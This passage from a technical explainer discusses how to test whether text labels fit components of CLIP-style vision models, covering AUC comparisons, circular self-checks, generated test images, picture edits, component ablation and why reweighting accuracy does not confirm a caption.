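Even among the top images, a description that fits some may not fit others. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) generated explanations of neurons from five of each neuron's top 20 samples, used them to simulate the activations on five others, and scored how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones. Explanations of visual neurons scored 0.160, hardly better than the 0.140 for explanations generated from random samples. The gap was larger for text neurons (0.240 against 0.149).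 This is a hard test, since activations within the top 20 probably don't differ much. It also leaves out samples with mid-range activations.

### Measuring the separation

Looking at images leaves room for wishful thinking, so it helps to put a number on the match. Suppose four held-out images from the pole have cosine similarities of 0.31, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.22 to the caption, and four random images have 0.27, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. There are 16 ways to pair a pole image with a random one. The first two pole images beat all four random images, and the other two beat three each, which makes 14 wins. The share of wins is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

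$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i > b_j] = \frac{14}{16} = 0.875$$

Here a_i are the similarities of the n pole images, b_j are those of the m random images, and a tie counts as half a win. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Adding a constant to all the similarities does not change the AUC, so the common offset between images and text does not affect it. The AUC also ignores the size of the differences, so Kopf and colleagues report a second measure, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the control values. In the example it is 0.045/0.036, or about 1.25.

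Eight images are far too few to test a caption. A caption unrelated to the component would still have a 4 in 70 chance (about 6%) of an AUC of at least 0.875, and a 1 in 70 chance of an AUC of 1. Someone who tried 5,000 unrelated captions on these eight images would find about 70 with an AUC of 1. The test therefore needs different images from those used to choose the caption.

The comparison can also run the other way, by asking whether images that show the concept have higher component scores than images that don't. The two versions catch different errors. Suppose 40% of a collection shows an animal, 10% a dog and 1% a poodle, and a component responds equally to every dog and to nothing else. If people mark each image as fitting the label or not, the results are:

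| Label | Does it fit pole images more often than random ones? | Do images that fit it score higher than the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| "poodle" | 0.55 | 0.95 |

A label should pass both versions of the test. "Animal" does fairly well in the first, because every pole image shows an animal, but poorly in the second, because most animals aren't dogs. "Poodle" does poorly in the first and fairly well in the second.

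### Checking CLIP's label with CLIP

In the worked example, the similarities could come from the same CLIP model that supplied the caption, but then the test is circular. After the last layer, an image with component score s has an embedding of roughly ē + s w + r, where ē is the mean image embedding, w is the component in the joint space and r is everything else. Its dot product with a caption t is

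$$e\cdot t \approx \bar{e}\cdot t + s\,(w\cdot t) + r\cdot t$$

Nearest-caption retrieval picked t because w · t is large, so images with a high s will tend to match t better whether or not t describes them. If the component raises the similarity of pole images by 0.03, and the remaining variation in similarity is normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, the AUC will be about 0.86 even if no person would accept the caption as a description of the images.

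The circular version is still useful for an early layer, where nothing guarantees that the mapped component predicts the final embedding. A high AUC there supports the mapping but not the wording of the label. CLIP's matches can differ systematically from a person's, and a test based on CLIP's own similarities would repeat such errors. *From What to How* searched ViT-B/16 for sparse-autoencoder features that contributed more than expected to confident matches with the wrong class name. Manual review confirmed 76 cases of ambiguous words, 78 of compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 of text printed in the picture and 57 of misleading correlations.

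One way to test a label is to use images that people have already annotated. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) presents INVERT, which chooses a neuron's label by its AUC on human-annotated concepts. An older measure, intersection over union, compares the image regions where a neuron is active with the regions that annotators marked. For one neuron, this overlap was zero for the class "ocean", although ocean pictures were among those that activated it most. *LINE* (2026) also uses AUC to compare labels from several methods, with values from about 0.6 to 1.00 in its examples. Human captions can replace annotations, but people rarely mention lighting or image quality, so an image may have a property that its caption omits.

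Most captions in a large pool have no annotated images. Kopf and colleagues therefore generate images of the label with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. They first tried this on the output neurons of four image classifiers, where the class name is the correct label. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and random labels 0.44 to 0.49, so the test separates correct labels from random ones in clear cases.

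Hidden neurons were harder to label. In the second-to-last layer of a ViT-B/16 classifier, INVERT's labels had an average score of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for CLIP-Dissect (another labelling method) and 0.53 for MILAN, which writes free descriptions. INVERT has an advantage because it also uses AUC to choose its labels. MILAN may have a disadvantage because labels such as "white areas" are hard for an image generator to depict. In a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, scores tended to fall towards the lower layers for all the methods tested.

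The test can be applied to a principal component by using the component score in place of the neuron's activation. An AUC near 0 would mean that the caption belongs at the other pole. Generated images only partly remove the circularity, because Stable Diffusion XL encodes its prompts with text encoders from the CLIP family, and Kopf and colleagues chose their prompt partly by comparing generated and real images in CLIP ViT-B/32.

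Testing with pictures of one concept at a time can also miss a response to a combination. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tested which pictures without an ox would raise a ResNet classifier's score for "ox". This score easily separated real ox pictures from generated pictures of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone (AUC above 0.98). With all three in one picture, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions more than half the time. A component that mixes food with indoor settings might likewise respond only weakly to either one alone.

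The easiest remedy is to use a second image-text model, since it needs no annotations. If the two models were trained on similar web data, they probably share some errors, but not all. Human raters are the most independent, provided that the task lets them disagree with the label. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) asked three raters per neuron to judge on a five-point scale whether a description matched the ten most activating images, and on average they agreed that it did. Raters may be generous when they see one description and ten images. A stricter test would show them images from the component's pole and middle with five captions, four taken from other components, and ask which caption separates the two groups. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

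### Labelling from the top images

The images at a pole can also supply the label in the first place. SemanticLens does this for neurons, mostly in a ResNet, and *From What to How* applied it to sparse-autoencoder features. The method collects the images with the highest activations, embeds them with a second model called MobileCLIP and averages the embeddings. SemanticLens also crops each image to the part that matters for the neuron. On ImageNet, the average settled down with about 30 images. With x̄ as the average, each candidate text t gets the score

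$$s(t) = \cos(\bar{x}, t) - \cos(\bar{x}, t_{\text{empty}})$$

where t_empty is the embedding of an empty prompt. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it can't change which label wins. It does provide a threshold, because a negative score means that the empty prompt fits the images better than the label does, and the neuron can then go without one. In the ResNet, three neurons that mattered for "ox" matched none of the predefined texts better than the empty prompt. On inspection, they turned out to respond to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, none of which was in the list of texts.

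Captioning the average embedding of a principal component's top images has several advantages over captioning the direction. It doesn't need direct projection or any other map into the joint space, so it works the same way at layer 3 as at layer 23. The average also resembles an ordinary image embedding much more than a component does, which helped the text generators that Hupert and colleagues tested on cluster centres. Averaging also suppresses incidental content. If the top images show dogs in unrelated surroundings, averaging 30 of them reduces the variance due to the surroundings by a factor of 30.

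Averaging can also produce a label that fits none of the images well. Suppose half the top images show tennis and half show mushrooms, and the two groups' embeddings are perpendicular. The captions "tennis" and "mushrooms" then each have a similarity of 0.71 to the average. A vague caption with a similarity of 0.6 to each group has a similarity of 0.85 to the average, so it is chosen as the label. To detect such cases, the SemanticLens study splits the images into two clusters and computes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clusters' summed embeddings. This measure is 0 when the sums point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular, as in the tennis example.

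The more serious drawback is that the method ignores the middle of the range. Thirty images out of 50,000 are the top 0.06%. If a component measures brightness, these might all be snowfields, and "snow" would describe them accurately. But in the middle of the range, the component would sort kitchens and streets by brightness, and "snow" would not help predict their order.

One can test whether a label describes a component's whole range or only its extremes by taking the held-out images with scores within one standard deviation of zero, splitting them at the median score, and computing the caption's AUC for separating the two halves. The AUC should stay clearly above 0.5 for "bright" but drop to about 0.5 for "snow". A low value rules out reading the component as a scale, but it doesn't refute a label such as "tiger", which describes only a rare feature at one end.

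### Changing the picture

All these tests measure correlation. Tigers and tall grass often appear together, so a component that responds to grass could pass many of the tests with the label "tiger". Separating the two requires an intervention, and the simplest is to edit the picture. If the label is "bright", one can brighten 100 photographs and record how much each photograph's score on the component rises. Each photograph is its own control, so its subject can't explain the change.

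*From What to How* edited pictures in this way to test a colour label in a CLIP model for skin images. A classifier trained on the model's embeddings seemed to use a sparse-autoencoder feature for red hues as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to the pictures, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. They then trained a second classifier while adding random amounts of the red-hue direction to the embeddings, so that it would learn to ignore that direction. Adding red to the pictures lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points. The first result shows that the original classifier relied on redness, and the second is good evidence that this direction encoded that redness.

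A component can also be turned into pictures. In an informal post, Ethan Smith computed principal components of CLIP's image embeddings and visualised them with unCLIP models, which generate pictures from such embeddings. One could vary the component's strength in a single photograph's embedding, decode each version and compare the pictures. But the decoder adds details of its own, and it was built for the embeddings of real images. A component from an earlier layer would also have to pass through the rest of the encoder before it could be decoded.

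### Removing or rescaling the component

The strongest test changes the component inside the model. With u as the component, μ as the mean activation and s = u · (x − μ) as the score, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)\,s\,u$$

Setting α to 0 removes the component's variation, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. The program then replaces x with x' and runs the rest of the encoder. Unlike a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is absent when its activation is zero, a component with a score of zero is at its average value. Removing a brightness component therefore gives every image average brightness along that direction. Removing a component with food at one pole and sport at the other would remove both, so it is best to report the effect for each pole separately.

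Suppose removing a component labelled "food" lowers zero-shot accuracy on food classes from 80% to 62%, and on all other classes from 76% to 75%. If removing other components with similar variance lowers accuracy by about 2 points in both groups, the label has passed a demanding test. A drop of 18 points in both groups would mean the component matters, but not specifically for food. Intermediate values of α provide a further check, because the effect should grow steadily as α moves away from 1. Very large values produce activations that no real image would cause.

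Intervention tests can also be circular. Removing a component after the last layer lowers an image's dot product with the caption by about s(w · t), which is large because the caption was chosen to match the component, so a fall in similarity to the caption isn't evidence that the label is right. A better measure is how well CLIP classifies photographs that people have sorted, although the class names still go through CLIP's text encoder.

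If intervening on a component changes nothing, its label may still be right, because other components may carry the same information or the model may make little use of this one. In the deletion tests of *From What to How*, ranking features by activation alone gave odd results at the first step in ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. This suggests that some strongly active features contribute nothing to the match with the class name, or even reduce it. A component with a large variance could be equally unimportant for classification.

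### Why better accuracy does not confirm a caption

Basile and colleagues also rescaled components, but for a different purpose. Their method, ResiDual, computes the principal components of every attention head's and MLP's output on ImageNet, gives each component a weight, and adds the reweighted outputs back together. It learns the weights from labelled training images while the class-name embeddings stay fixed. They report results for seven models on each of ten datasets. Two of the models process only images, so for these the average embedding of each class's images replaces the class-name embedding.

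The table shows the average accuracy over the ten datasets for the five image-text models. In the fourth column, the method reweights only the components of the final output embedding. The last column shows a comparison method that learns an unrestricted linear map of the output without using components.

| Model | Unmodified | Components of heads and MLPs | Components of the output | Linear map |
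|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 60% | 85% | 75% | 86% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 69% | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B | 67% | 88% | 81% | 89% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L | 70% | 92% | 84% | 91% |
| BLIP ViT-L | 59% | 88% | 74% | 86% |

The method achieves these large gains with few weights. In CLIP ViT-L, it learns about 43,000, compared with 590,000 for the linear map, and reweighting the output takes only 768. The output column is the closest to the whole residual stream, and its gains are smaller. On photographs of house numbers, reweighting the components of heads and MLPs improved CLIP ViT-L from 58% to 86%, but reweighting those of the output improved it only to 70%. Basile and colleagues suggest that the output lacks features relevant to this task.

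None of this depends on a caption. For two classes a and b, an output component with weight λ_k and score s_k changes the difference between the class scores by roughly

$$\lambda_k\,s_k\,\big(w_k\cdot(t_a - t_b)\big)$$

where t_a and t_b are the embeddings of the class names. The component's own label doesn't appear, so one could shuffle the labels of all the components and the accuracy would stay exactly the same. Training will also favour a component for blue sky if it helps to tell aircraft from frogs, and that is no reason to label it "aircraft".

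The accuracy isn't evidence for a particular set of axes either. When Basile and colleagues computed the components from each dataset's own images instead of ImageNet, the average stayed at 92% in OpenCLIP ViT-L and 88% in OpenCLIP ViT-B, the two models they tried. Yet in the later layers the heads' components differed considerably between datasets, so their captions could well differ too. The linear map, which uses no named axes, does about as well.

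In one of their experiments, the most accurate version had less fitting descriptions than a less accurate one. They weighted whole heads of OpenCLIP ViT-L, not components, to recognise handwritten digits, then described the output embeddings with three texts. Keeping only the 5% of heads that did best on labelled digits gave 85% accuracy, and all three texts were about numbers of subjects. Learning a weight for every head raised accuracy to 97%, but the texts were "An image of three subjects", "Aerial view of a coral reef" and "detailed macro shot".

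Reweighting could test the captions if they were used to predict the weights. Before training, someone who sees only the captions would mark the components that should matter for a task, such as those about digits for house numbers. If the marked components then received larger weights than an equally large set chosen with shuffled captions, the captions would have helped predict the weights. In the Waterbirds experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues, the labels similarly determined in advance which heads to switch off.
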